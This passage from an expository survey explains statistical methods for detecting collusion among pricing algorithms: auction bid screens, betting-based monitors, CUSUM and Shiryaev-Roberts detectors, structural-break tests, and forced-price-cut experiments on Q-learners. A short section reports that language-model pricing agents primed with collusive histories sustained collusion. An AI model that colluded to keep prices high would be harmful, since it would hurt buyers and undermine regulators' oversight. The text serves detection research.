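where $m_i$ is seller *i*'s marginal revenue, the change in its revenue per unit increase in its own price. Mathematicians call a condition of this kind a variational inequality. At an equilibrium with prices below any cap, marginal revenue is zero and so is the gap. If a seller charges too much, its marginal revenue is negative, and the gap grows with the size of the mistake.

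The regulator solves an inverse problem, estimating demand from observed prices rather than finding equilibrium prices from known demand. It chooses the demand coefficients that minimize the sum of the gaps in the observed prices. It then tests whether the remaining gaps follow the distribution assumed for competing sellers, which in the experiments is exponential with an unknown mean. The test statistic is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the remaining gaps and that of the best-fitting exponential.

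Hespanhol and Aswani simulated one data set at each of eight sizes, from 10 to 500 rounds. Competing sellers passed the test at all eight sizes, while sellers that maximised their joint revenue failed at every size except 10 rounds. The average fitted gap was 0.03 to 0.05 under competition (the true average was 0.05) and 3 to 9 under collusion. A single run per size gives little information about error rates, but the difference between the gaps is large.

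The test does not use that contrast, because it checks the shape of the distribution and not its average. In the run with 10 rounds, the colluding sellers passed with an average gap of about 8. A regulator would do better to also limit the size of the gaps. The shape is also a poor criterion for honest learners, because their mistakes shrink over time and so their pooled gaps need not look exponential. Hespanhol and Aswani leave learning agents to future work.

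The model has no costs, but with linear demand a constant unit cost only shifts a coefficient that the regulator estimates anyway. A deeper difficulty is that a regulator who sees prices but not sales could mistake collusion for competition. When two sellers maximise joint revenue, each takes into account that raising its price sends customers to the other. The resulting equations have the same form as those for two competitors whose goods are closer substitutes. The regulator could therefore fit collusive prices perfectly with the wrong demand coefficients, so it is unclear how far the simulated rejections would carry over to other markets.

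### Auctions in which every bid is public

In some procurement auctions, firms submit sealed bids for a contract, the lowest bid wins, and the winner is paid what it bid. Once the bids are public, anyone can check whether the winner could have bid slightly more and still won.

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) examined public-works auctions in Japan, 7,111 held by cities and 78,272 by a national ministry. They found that there tend to be few losing bids just above the winning bid. This pattern is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have bid higher with little risk of losing.

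The test works even if costs are hidden and differ for every firm and every auction. Suppose a firm bids *b* with cost *c* and expects to win with probability $D_0$. If it raised its bid by a fraction ρ, it would expect to win with probability $D_1$. If its bid is the best one for that auction, then

$$(b-c)\,D_0\;\ge\;\big((1+\rho)b-c\big)\,D_1 .$$

Rearranging gives $bD_0-(1+\rho)bD_1\ge c(D_0-D_1)$. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often, so $D_0\ge(1+\rho)D_1$. This inequality does not involve the cost, so it also holds for averages over auctions with different costs.

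For example, if firms that win 25% of the auctions they enter are competitive, raising every bid by 0.5% should reduce their win rate to 24.88% or less. If the record shows that they would still have won 24.975%, losing only one win in a thousand, some of their bids were too low to be competitive.

Chassang and colleagues link the results the regulator observes to the expectations in the inequality by assuming that firms see past bids and are right on average about their chances of winning. The regulator must select auctions using only what a firm knew before bidding. For example, it can study all bids above 90% of the reserve price, the most the buyer will pay, but it cannot limit the sample to auctions that a particular firm won. The theory also assumes that winning one contract does not affect a firm's later costs, so it does not cover firms that run short of capacity.

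The same figures show how widespread the problem is. In a supplement, Chassang and colleagues derive the largest share of bids that could be competitive. Leaving aside sampling error, it is

$$1-\frac{D_1(1+\kappa)-D_0}{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\rho\Big(1+\frac1M\Big),$$

where *M* is the highest markup over cost that the regulator considers possible. In the example, with no limit on markups, at most 80% of the bids can be competitive. If the regulator is sure that markups never exceed 50%, the limit falls to 77%.

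Firms could also have bid less. In the Japanese data, a 2% lower bid would have raised a firm's chance of winning by 349% in the city auctions and 307% in the national ones. The effect on profit depends on the markup. At a markup of 5%, the cut would have left 58% of the original profit on each contract, so a firm in the city auctions would have earned about 2.6 times as much overall. At a markup below 2%, the firm would have lost money on each contract. The regulator therefore has to assume a minimum markup to draw conclusions from bids that seem too high.

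Testing both changes together is stronger than testing each alone, because a single cost must explain why the firm neither raised nor lowered its bid. In a borderline case in the supplement, each change taken separately is consistent with full competition. But costs must be at the bottom of the allowed range in at least 25% of cases to explain why firms didn't bid higher, and at the top in at least 78% to explain why they didn't bid lower. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some of the bids cannot be competitive.

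Some evidence connects the pattern with actual cartels. It is much stronger among bids above 90% of the reserve price than among those below 80%. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the pattern disappeared once the investigation began. Firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. Still, Chassang and colleagues caution that firms can fail the test without colluding, and may still be colluding if they later pass it. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, found that firms told of suspicions against them changed their bids enough to weaken such a test but apparently kept colluding.

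### A continuing audit

The 2024 audit runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance. Hartline and colleagues end by asking whether it could run continuously, and the betting methods described earlier provide most of what that would require.

Let σ be a rule that replaces some of the seller's prices with others, and let $\pi_t^\sigma(p)$ be the probability of posting *p* under that rule. If the seller posts $p_t$, the audit's estimate of what the rule would have gained in that round simplifies to

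$$G_t=(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\left[\frac{\pi_t^\sigma(p_t)}{\pi_t(p_t)}-1\right].$$

Given the past, this estimate is unbiased, which betting requires. With a minimum probability of 0.01, it can be as high as 99. It never falls below −1, provided the top price is 1 and the regulator leaves out replacements that would sell below cost. The factor $1+\lambda G_t$ is therefore never negative for a stake λ between 0 and 1, and it is a valid e-value if the rule gains nothing on average. The huge values that widen Azuma's margin don't affect this guarantee, because they are positive and can only increase the factor.

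In the pricing game, suppose a seller posts High in 99% of rounds and Low in 1%, while its rival always posts High. The regulator sees only what the seller earned. With the best stake, λ = 1/150, wealth shrinks by 0.4% each time the seller posts High and grows by 66% each time it posts Low. Wealth reaches 80 after about 4,000 rounds. A monitor with the full payoff table and a stake of 0.4 needed 30 rounds to reach the same level.

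This bet can win only in rounds when the seller posts Low, so a seller can defeat it by never posting Low. The regulator can prevent this by reversing the bet, so that the seller has to earn a pass, as in the original audit. The null hypothesis is now that the seller's average regret against the rule is at least $2r$, and each round multiplies wealth by $1+\lambda(2r-G_t)$. Large values of $G_t$ reduce wealth, so the stake can be no more than about 0.01. Keeping the stake fixed makes the test valid for average regret, for the same reason as with honest learners.

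Because the regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, it runs a separate process for every combination of a replacement rule and a possible cost. The seller passes once the processes for all the rules are above the threshold at the same time for at least one cost. Five prices allow 5⁵ = 3,125 rules. With ten possible costs and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 3,125 × 10/0.05 = 625,000, but only its logarithm, about 13, affects the waiting time. By a rough calculation, a seller with a regret of 0.1 would pass after about a million rounds, compared with 1.41 billion for the original audit. The regulator could check after every round.

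The auction test is easier to convert. If every firm is competitive, raising the winning bid by 0.5% should lose the contract in at least 0.5% of auctions on average. The regulator can bet that the increase would lose the contract less often than that. Losing bids do not affect the bet, since a higher bid would have lost too. With a stake of 0.8, the regulator's wealth grows by 0.4% whenever the winner could have bid 0.5% more and still won, and falls by 80% whenever it could not. If only one winner in a thousand has a rival within 0.5%, wealth reaches 20 after about 1,260 auctions, less than a fifth of those in the Japanese city data.

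## Detecting collusion that begins partway through

Sellers may compete for years before they start to collude. Gauthier and colleagues motivate their tests with play that drifts away from equilibrium, but their bounds on detection time assume that the deviation is present from the first round. If it starts later, the alarm can take far longer, because the monitor loses money for as long as the sellers compete.

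In the pricing game with a stake of λ = 0.4, a tolerance of 0.04 and a threshold of 80, each round in which both sellers post High multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 1.144. If they do so from the start, the alarm comes in round 33. Each round in which both post Low multiplies wealth by 1 − 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.984, so every hundred rounds of competition add about twelve rounds to the time needed to detect later collusion. After 1,000 rounds of competition, the monitor has about a ten-millionth of its initial wealth and needs 153 rounds of collusion to reach 80. After 10,000, it needs about 1,232.

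In this game the tolerance causes the whole loss. In other games, wealth can shrink even when there is no tolerance and the bets are fair, because a percentage gain does not fully make up for an equal percentage loss.

Spreading the initial wealth over all stakes between 0 and 1 preserves more of it but hardly shortens the wait for an alarm. After 1,000 competitive rounds, the mixture still has a fortieth of its initial wealth, because the smallest bets have lost almost nothing. But those bets also grow slowly, so the alarm takes 149 rounds of collusion instead of 153. After 10,000 competitive rounds it takes about 1,235, no better than with the single stake. The delay follows from the earlier inequality between wealth and regret. By round 1,000 the sellers have an unused allowance of 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, and each collusive round uses up only 0.36 of it, so no bet with a fixed stake can rise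 back above its starting value before 112 rounds of collusion.

### Starting a new test in every round

The remedy is to prevent the sellers' earlier compliance from offsetting later evidence of collusion. Statisticians in quality control faced the same problem with machines that run well for months and then go out of adjustment. E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM procedure in 1954, and the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure followed in the 1960s. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended both from likelihood ratios to e-values in general, so they can be used with the payoff test.

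Imagine that a new gambler arrives in every round with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis from then on. CUSUM tracks the richest gambler, and Shiryaev-Roberts tracks the total wealth of all of them. The monitor does not have to keep separate accounts. If $E_t$ is the factor for round *t*, here 1 − λ($X_t$ + ε), then

$$M_t^{\text{CUSUM}}=E_t\,\max\{M_{t-1}^{\text{CUSUM}},\,1\},\qquad M_t^{\text{SR}}=E_t\,\big(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}}+1\big),$$

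and both start at zero.

While both sellers post Low, CUSUM stays at 0.984, because the newest gambler has lost in only one round and so always has the most money. The Shiryaev-Roberts total settles at 0.984/0.016 = 61.5, where each round's losses equal the new unit added. The table shows what happens when collusion begins after 1,000 competitive rounds.

| Rounds of collusion | Single test | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
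|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.98 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 0.0000004 | 3.8 | 259 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 15 | 1,016 |
| 40 | 0.00002 | 217 | 15,082 |
| 48 | 0.00006 | 637 | 44,259 |

The last two columns would be the same after 10,000 competitive rounds, but a threshold of 80 would no longer make sense for them. Shiryaev-Roberts would stay just below 80 throughout the competitive period and pass it in the second round of collusion.

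### What the threshold now guarantees

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a single test will ever raise a false alarm. This limit no longer holds when the test is restarted repeatedly. If honest sellers experiment at random and a new gambler starts every round forever, one gambler will eventually have a lucky streak long enough to set off the alarm. The monitor can only control the average time until a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length.

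Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a nonnegative process whose expected value, whenever the monitor stops, is at most the expected number of rounds so far. Shiryaev-Roberts satisfies this because only one new unit enters per round and the bets are no better than fair. When the total reaches *b*, its expected value is at least *b*, so the threshold *b* is a lower bound on the expected number of rounds. CUSUM never exceeds the Shiryaev-Roberts total, so the same threshold is valid for it.

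Suppose the monitor accepts one false alarm per 10,000 rounds on average, or one in 27 years of daily prices. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so with four processes it is enough to set each threshold at 4 × 10,000 = 40,000. Shiryaev-Roberts then raises the alarm after 48 rounds of collusion and CUSUM after 79.

A regulator that watches 100 such markets could get a false alarm every 100 days. To cut this to one a year, it needs an average run length of 36,500 rounds in each market and a threshold of 146,000. The higher threshold delays the Shiryaev-Roberts alarm only from round 48 to round 57.

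CUSUM is slower here only because it uses a threshold designed for the larger statistic. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the monitor can calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal in that case by a standard worst-case measure of delay. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts when play before the change is irregular, since a lower threshold is hard to justify there. They apply their method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins over eight seasons, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. It signals an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

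A detector can have a long average run length and still be useless. For example, one that tosses a coin and raises the alarm in round one on heads and in round 20,000 on tails has an average run length of about 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on false alarms by fixed times. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors provide such a limit automatically: the chance of a false alarm by round *t* is at most *t*/*b*. In the example with four processes, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 rounds is at most 500/10,000 = 5%. To keep that chance to 5% over the first 10,000 rounds, the monitor would need a threshold of 800,000 for each process, and detection would take 70 rounds.

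*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a lower bound on detection delay, which limits how much faster any detector could be. For long average run lengths γ, the worst-case average delay is at least about log γ divided by the KL divergence of play after the change from the closest play that the null permits. In the pricing game, the closest permitted play has both sellers post High in a random tenth of rounds. The divergence is then log 10, so the lower bound is about four rounds for γ = 10,000.

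A stake of 25 comes close to this. For the deviation to Low, $X_t$ + 0.04 is at most 0.04, so the factor never falls below zero and the stake is allowed. Each round of collusion multiplies wealth by 10, and the alarm comes in the fifth. Each Low price reduces every current gambler's wealth to zero. A single test could not recover from that, but here a new gambler arrives in the next round. The drawback is that five consecutive rounds of High from both sellers trigger an alarm, even if the two learners just happened to experiment at the same time.

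Like a burn-in period, restarts also discard a learner's earlier good record, so they can flag a learner that has met its regret guarantee, such as the Hedge program whose payoffs swapped. Restarts therefore suit programs that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds, which is stricter than the usual requirement.

### Spending a fixed error budget

A monitor that cannot accept an eventual false alarm can restart on a budget. Instead of giving every new gambler 1 unit, it gives the one who starts in round *s* a smaller sum $\pi_s$, chosen so that all the sums together never exceed 1. The recursion becomes

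$$D_t=E_t\,(D_{t-1}+\pi_t).$$

Since the total stake is at most 1, the old threshold of 1/α limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. Saha and Ramdas (2026) suggest stakes proportional to $1/\big(s\,(1+\log s)^2\big)$ in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. These shrink almost as slowly as possible while keeping the total finite.

Later gamblers start with less money, so later collusion takes longer to detect. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which collusion begins. With a single test, the delay grows much faster, in proportion to the length of the competitive period. The table compares the methods in the pricing game, all with a stake of 0.4 unless stated.

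| Method | Threshold per process | False alarm guarantee | Delay after 1,000 competitive rounds | Delay after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 80 | 5% ever | 153 | 1,232 |
| Single test, mixture of stakes | 80 | 5% ever | 149 | about 1,235 |
| CUSUM | 40,000 | One per 10,000 rounds on average | 79 | 79 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | 40,000 | One per 10,000 rounds on average | 48 | 48 |
| Restarts on a budget | 80 | 5% ever | 87 | 108 |

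Shiryaev-Roberts is the natural choice for a regulator that can investigate a false alarm and then reset the detector. The budget is better when one false alarm does lasting damage, such as when players respond to it with permanent punishment.

### Gradual drift

Collusion may also develop slowly. Suppose that, after 1,000 competitive rounds, the share of rounds in which both sellers post High rises steadily from zero to 100% over the next 1,000. The monitor's log wealth starts to grow only once that share passes about 11%. By a rough calculation using the thresholds in the table, Shiryaev-Roberts raises the alarm about 370 rounds after the rise begins, CUSUM after about 480 and the single test after about 640.

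If the drift is spread over 10,000 rounds instead, Shiryaev-Roberts takes longer to raise an alarm, about 1,800 rounds, but by then the sellers post High in only 18% of rounds, compared with 37% in the faster drift. If the sellers stop drifting once they post High in a tenth of rounds, they stay within the tolerance, and no detector that uses that tolerance should raise an alarm.

The false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how the change happens. Shin and colleagues allow the starting time to depend on earlier play, as it would if a price war prompted the sellers to collude. But their bounds on delay assume that play after the change follows a fixed pattern. If the size of the change is unknown, the monitor can average over different stakes, as in a single test.

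### A change in conduct or a change in the market

If a monitor running the payoff test updates its payoff table when costs or demand change, a seller that responds competitively to the change loses no payoff and raises no alarm. With an outdated table, the same response can look like collusion.

A monitor that sees only prices is in a weaker position. Saha and Ramdas's detector raises an alarm when the record is inconsistent with every hypothesis of unchanging behaviour, so it needs no competitive benchmark. But a cost shock triggers it as readily as a cartel does, and it cannot detect collusion that was there from the beginning. To avoid mistaking cost shocks for collusion, economists who study past cartels model how prices normally respond to costs and demand, then look for a structural break, a date at which that relationship changes.

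Crede (2015), in *A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion*, looked for collusion in monthly pasta prices in Italy, Spain and France from 2003 to 2012. Italy had a cartel from October 2006 to March 2008, Spain had one for three months in 2007, and France had none. The price of durum wheat rose sharply at the same time, so pasta prices rose in all three countries, by up to 82% in Italy, 49% in Spain and around 30% in France. Crede modelled monthly price changes using changes in household spending and in the costs of wheat, labour, energy and borrowing, with delays that he fitted to the period before 2007. He then tested whether the relationship stayed the same.

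At least seven of nine versions of the test detected a break at the 5% level in Italy and in Spain, and two detected one in France. The cost data were essential, because when Crede left them out, the tests based on moving windows detected a break in France too.

Crede dates the first Italian break to June 2007 and concludes that the screen detected the cartel nine months before the competition authority did. This overstates what a monitor could have known at the time, because the dating method picks the breaks that best fit the whole record up to 2012, including years of prices from after the cartel's collapse. The break also comes eight months after the cartel formed, when the cartel first visibly affected prices. Crede acknowledges that a cartel could escape detection by raising prices in many very small steps, though he expects this to make collusion less stable.

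Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel (2016), in *Cartel Dating*, also found that a cartel's effect on prices began and ended later than the agreement itself. They studied 156 monthly prices of sodium chlorate, a chemical used to bleach paper pulp, and controlled for electricity and labour costs, pulp production, production capacity and the two previous months' prices. The European Commission had dated the cartel from September 1994 to February 2000, but the price breaks came in January 1995 and February 2002, and prices took another year to return fully to the estimated competitive level. Using the official dates instead would lower the estimated damages by about 28%.

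Two of the three economists had been expert witnesses for the claimants, who benefit from a longer cartel period. The result also depends on the minimum length allowed for a regime. The breaks are clear if the minimum is 10% of the record, but they fall short of the stricter, simulated critical values if it is 15%. That may be because the period before the cartel was only about 15% of the record.

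Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used breaks for a different purpose, to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four markers: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers had their largest break within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

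A break of this kind shows only that a station changed how it sets prices. The evidence of collusion comes from comparing markets. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a given station would. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not for stations without local competitors. Those stations should also have gained if the software had merely helped them track costs or demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

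Comparison markets could also help a monitor that works in real time. One of the e-detectors that Shin and colleagues describe tests whether two streams of data have stopped following the same distribution. A wheat shock that moves Italian and French pasta prices equally would not set it off, whereas a cartel in one country could. This works only if the two markets behaved alike before the change and respond alike to shocks. The pasta markets didn't quite meet that condition, because Crede had to fit different delays between cost and price changes for each country.

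## What an alarm does and does not show

When the payoff test raises an alarm, the monitor has good evidence that some player could have earned more per round with another action if the others had played the same way. The monitor does not know why the player passed up the extra profit. That player may also have complied while others deviated. Two sellers who both post High in the pricing game forgo 0.4 a round whether they fear a price war, run badly trained programs or face costs that the monitor has got wrong. The monitor needs more evidence to choose among these explanations, mostly about what happens after someone changes a price.

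### Rival explanations

Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. The sign of this is a price war that costs the seller who started it more than the price cut earned. The two-round price war described earlier meets this test if the sellers are patient.

Now suppose both sellers return to High after a single round of Low. The price record looks almost the same, but the undercutter gains 0.4 and loses only 0.3. Against such a rival, a seller that always posted Low would earn 1.0 and 0.3 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for always posting High. A price war therefore doesn't by itself show that threats hold prices up, and the investigator has to add up the payoffs to see whether undercutting is profitable.

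If the sellers have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, rivals react weakly or not at all to a price cut, and the seller who made it profits. High prices should then also appear where threats cannot work, such as among programs that keep no memory of past prices, and they should fall if the programs explore more.

Programs can also reach high prices without threats. In the example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the optimizer ignores its rival, so it doesn't retaliate when the learner cuts its price, and only the optimizer has regret. In other cases, high prices depend on both programs learning at the same time and end if one learns while the other stays fixed.

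The payoff table may be wrong. Suppose an undercutting seller has enough stock for only half of the buyers it attracts, so that undercutting earns 0.5 instead of 1.0. High is then the best reply to High, but a monitor that uses the original table and a stake of 0.4 still raises an alarm in round 30. If the seller tries Low, its earnings in those rounds will show that the table is wrong. Understating a seller's costs causes a similar error.

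Finally, if the payoff table is outdated, a shock that affects every seller, such as the jump in wheat prices, can make them all seem to start forgoing profit on the same date.

| Explanation | What follows a price cut by one seller | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The rival cuts too, and the first seller loses more than it gained | Prices fall if the programs are impatient or have no memory |
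| Failure to learn | The rival reacts weakly or not at all, and the cut pays | Prices stay high without memory and fall with more exploration |
| Coupled learning without threats | No retaliation, though a learning rival may adapt over many rounds | Regret is lopsided, or prices fall when only one program is learning |
| Wrong payoff table | The cut earns less than the table predicts | The alarm disappears at another plausible cost or capacity |
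| Common shock | The rival reacts as it did before the shock | Prices move on the same date in comparable markets |

### A forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known search for such punishments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two identical sellers, each with a unit cost of 1 and a choice of 15 prices. The prices ranged from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93, which maximises joint profit.

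Each seller ran Q-learning. The program keeps a table *Q* that estimates the total discounted profit from posting price *a* when *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 prices the table has 15³ = 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\rho)\,Q(s,a)+\rho\,\big[\text{profit}+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

where *s′* is the new pair of prices, ρ is the learning rate and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. At first the program posts random prices. As time passes, it more and more often posts the price with the highest entry. The researchers stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings this took about 850,000 rounds, or 19 months for sellers that reprice every minute.

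They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}},$$

which is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. It ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

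The payoff test would flag these sellers. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. At that price, each seller earns about 0.32 a round but could earn 0.35 by cutting its price to about 1.6. With two sellers and 15 prices, the test needs 30 wealth processes, so the threshold at the 5% level is 600. With λ = 1, the alarm comes after about 210 rounds. A tolerance of 0.031 would cover almost the whole gap in earnings.

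To find out why the programs did not cut their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn most against its rival's current price. Both programs then followed the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. It typically reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3–4%, or 0.6 to 0.8 of one round's profit at this discount factor.

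When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. This is hard to explain if the programs were just drifting back to their usual prices, as they might after any disturbance, without punishing anyone.

Two comparisons support the same conclusion. The profit gain fell to 16% when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, and programs without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. The researchers also calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they reached, and on average their payoffs were only 0.2% below the best achievable. However, they were rarely in equilibrium in situations that did not arise.

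### Genuine or spurious

High prices, and even apparent price wars, can come from poor learning, which challenges these results. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) trained programs to operate batteries, and the programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that imperfect exploration, more than sophistication, could be responsible, and that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the programs learn.

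In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) re-examined the Q-learning program in a market with only two prices. They found that sellers did not systematically learn collusive strategies and that many of the high prices came from strategies without a reward-and-punishment scheme. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut, as the one-round price war above illustrates. This objection is strongest against studies that report only the path of prices. Calvano and colleagues also report what the cut cost the seller, but only for deviations lasting one round or five, and a better-chosen deviation might still have been profitable.

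Another objection is that the gains come too late to matter to the program. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1% of the same profit today, so gains that arrive after hundreds of thousands of rounds are practically worthless. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers must run the same program with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperforms that program. They argue that sellers would probably need an explicit agreement to manage all this.

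Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the 2020 experiment, answered part of the challenge in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They accept that some programs reach high prices by mistake, and they trace the mistake to how the programs explore. They simulated two sellers of identical goods with a unit cost of 1 and buyers who would pay up to 2. The programs had no memory, so threats were impossible. Those that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

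Other programs started with very high estimates of what each price would earn and moved to another price when the one they tried earned less than estimated, rather than exploring at random. These programs settled on prices well above cost, and they also did so when they had a memory but gave almost no weight to the future. A forced price cut brought no punishment in either case, whereas the patient programs that had explored at random did punish cuts.

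The 2023 paper also discusses work by Banchio and Mantegazza that explains one way such mistakes persist. A Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took. In a game like the pricing game, two programs without memory can therefore keep alternating between High and Low, because their estimates for Low change faster than those for High. With more random exploration, they learn to post Low.

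Epivent and Lambin noticed that the 2020 programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues point out that some textbook punishment strategies do the same, but concede that the behaviour is puzzling. An investigator who can force a price cut should therefore also force a rise, to see whether the reaction is specific to undercutting. In a later conference paper, Xavier Lambin argues that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

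Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in *Collusion by mistake* that certain more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so better software might bring prices down, though theory does not guarantee this. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) studies actor-critic programs, which learn a strategy and an estimate of its value together, in a market where firms choose quantities. If the programs respond only to the last price, they can learn the stage-game equilibrium. If they respond to a suitably richer summary of past play, they never converge to that equilibrium and have a positive probability of learning a collusive one.

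High prices from these programs thus have at least two causes, and researchers disagree about how often each occurs. Studies of real markets have not settled the question. Calvano and colleagues note that the research on German petrol stations and Amazon sellers typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices.

### Newer programs and language models

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines whether firms would choose programs that collude. Each seller picks a type of pretrained program and a rule for adapting it during a limited number of rounds. The types are Q-learners, large language models and programs using UCB, a method that favours actions whose payoff is still uncertain. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang estimated the payoffs of each pairing by simulation and looked for equilibria in the sellers' choices.

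With equal costs, each kind of program had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Unequal costs substantially reduced collusion when sellers chose their programs rationally. But in the 2020 experiment, where both sellers had to use the same program, the profit gain was still 71% when one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the pretrained programs, meaning threats of punishment that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out. This is consistent with the 2020 finding that programs are rarely in equilibrium after unfamiliar events. An investigator who requires evidence of a fully rational punishment scheme may therefore find none even in a market where prices are high.

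The language-model agents that received a more collusive history before the game tended to sustain collusion, or to restore it after the other side had exploited them. The instructions and past records in such an agent's prompt are therefore evidence, in addition to its play. An investigator could give a copy of the agent a competitive history and check whether its prices fall.

A single average can also hide several kinds of behaviour. Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices. They converged to collusive equilibria when few prices were available and increasingly to price cycles when there were more. Siegieda's *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reran Klein's market 1,000 times for each of three memory settings. Some pairs settled on the monopoly price, some settled on a different fixed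 price, and others cycled. When both programs had the same memory, only a minority reached the monopoly outcome.

In such a cycle, sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a high price. The cuts resemble a price war, but no seller is punishing another. An investigator should therefore establish the normal pattern before interpreting a series of cuts as retaliation.

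### Retraining one program

A regulator that only observes play sees few price cuts that could show how the programs' final strategies respond, because programs try random prices most often while their strategies are still changing. In the mid-range version of the 2020 experiment, each program posted a random price in only about one round in 5,000 by the time its strategy had settled.

The rival also does not have to respond at all. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, gave two Q-learners five prices to choose from and let each see only its own previous price. Across 100 simulations, their final prices were on average closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one program to undercut, the rival did not change its price. The program that had undercut punished itself by lowering its own price even further in the next rounds before returning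 to the high one.

This behaviour survives because a program that undercuts once at random returns to its learned strategy in the next round and suffers the self-inflicted loss. It would discover that undercutting is profitable only if it explored two rounds in a row, which almost never happens once exploration is rare. Courthoud notes that the pattern meets Harrington's definition of collusion. It looks more like a failure to learn, since the program would do better by not punishing itself. A ban on programs that use rivals' past prices would not have prevented it.

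Courthoud proposes a test that retrains one program while holding the other's strategy fixed. The tester resets the first program's exploration to its initial level and lets it learn again. The retrained program earned more than before, both when the programs saw only their own prices and when they saw each other's. Retraining brought no improvement in a control case where the rival always posted the competitive price.

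These gains seem to conflict with the 2020 finding that the programs could hardly have done better against each other. Courthoud's coarser price grid may explain part of the difference.

Even in principle, the test also detects collusion only when it is badly enforced. If the rival answers undercutting with one round of Low, a retrained seller learns to post Low and raises its average from 0.6 to 0.65. If the rival answers with two rounds, a patient seller learns to post High again and gains nothing, so the test does not flag it. Luo and colleagues report that Q-learning can produce strategies that keep colluding even with a best-responding opponent. Retraining would also flag a seller whose program was merely incompetent, and Courthoud's control does not cover that case.

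The result of retraining is more informative when the payoff test has already raised an alarm. If the retrained program returns to High although Low would earn more in any single round, the rival's reactions must be making High worthwhile, which is strong evidence of punishment. If the program finds a more profitable strategy, the seller was missing profits, whether or not it was also colluding. The test must retrain each seller in turn while the other is frozen. In the optimizer example, retraining the learner changes nothing, but retraining the optimizer reveals a large gain that would vanish if the learner could adapt.

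This test is hard to run in real markets because the authority would have to control every program in the market, stop the rivals from learning and make one firm bear the losses from renewed exploration. Courthoud therefore offers a version that needs only one firm's prices and profits and whatever its program could observe. For each situation and price, the method takes the most recent recorded profit and the situation that followed. It then calculates the strategy that would have been best if the market always behaved that way.

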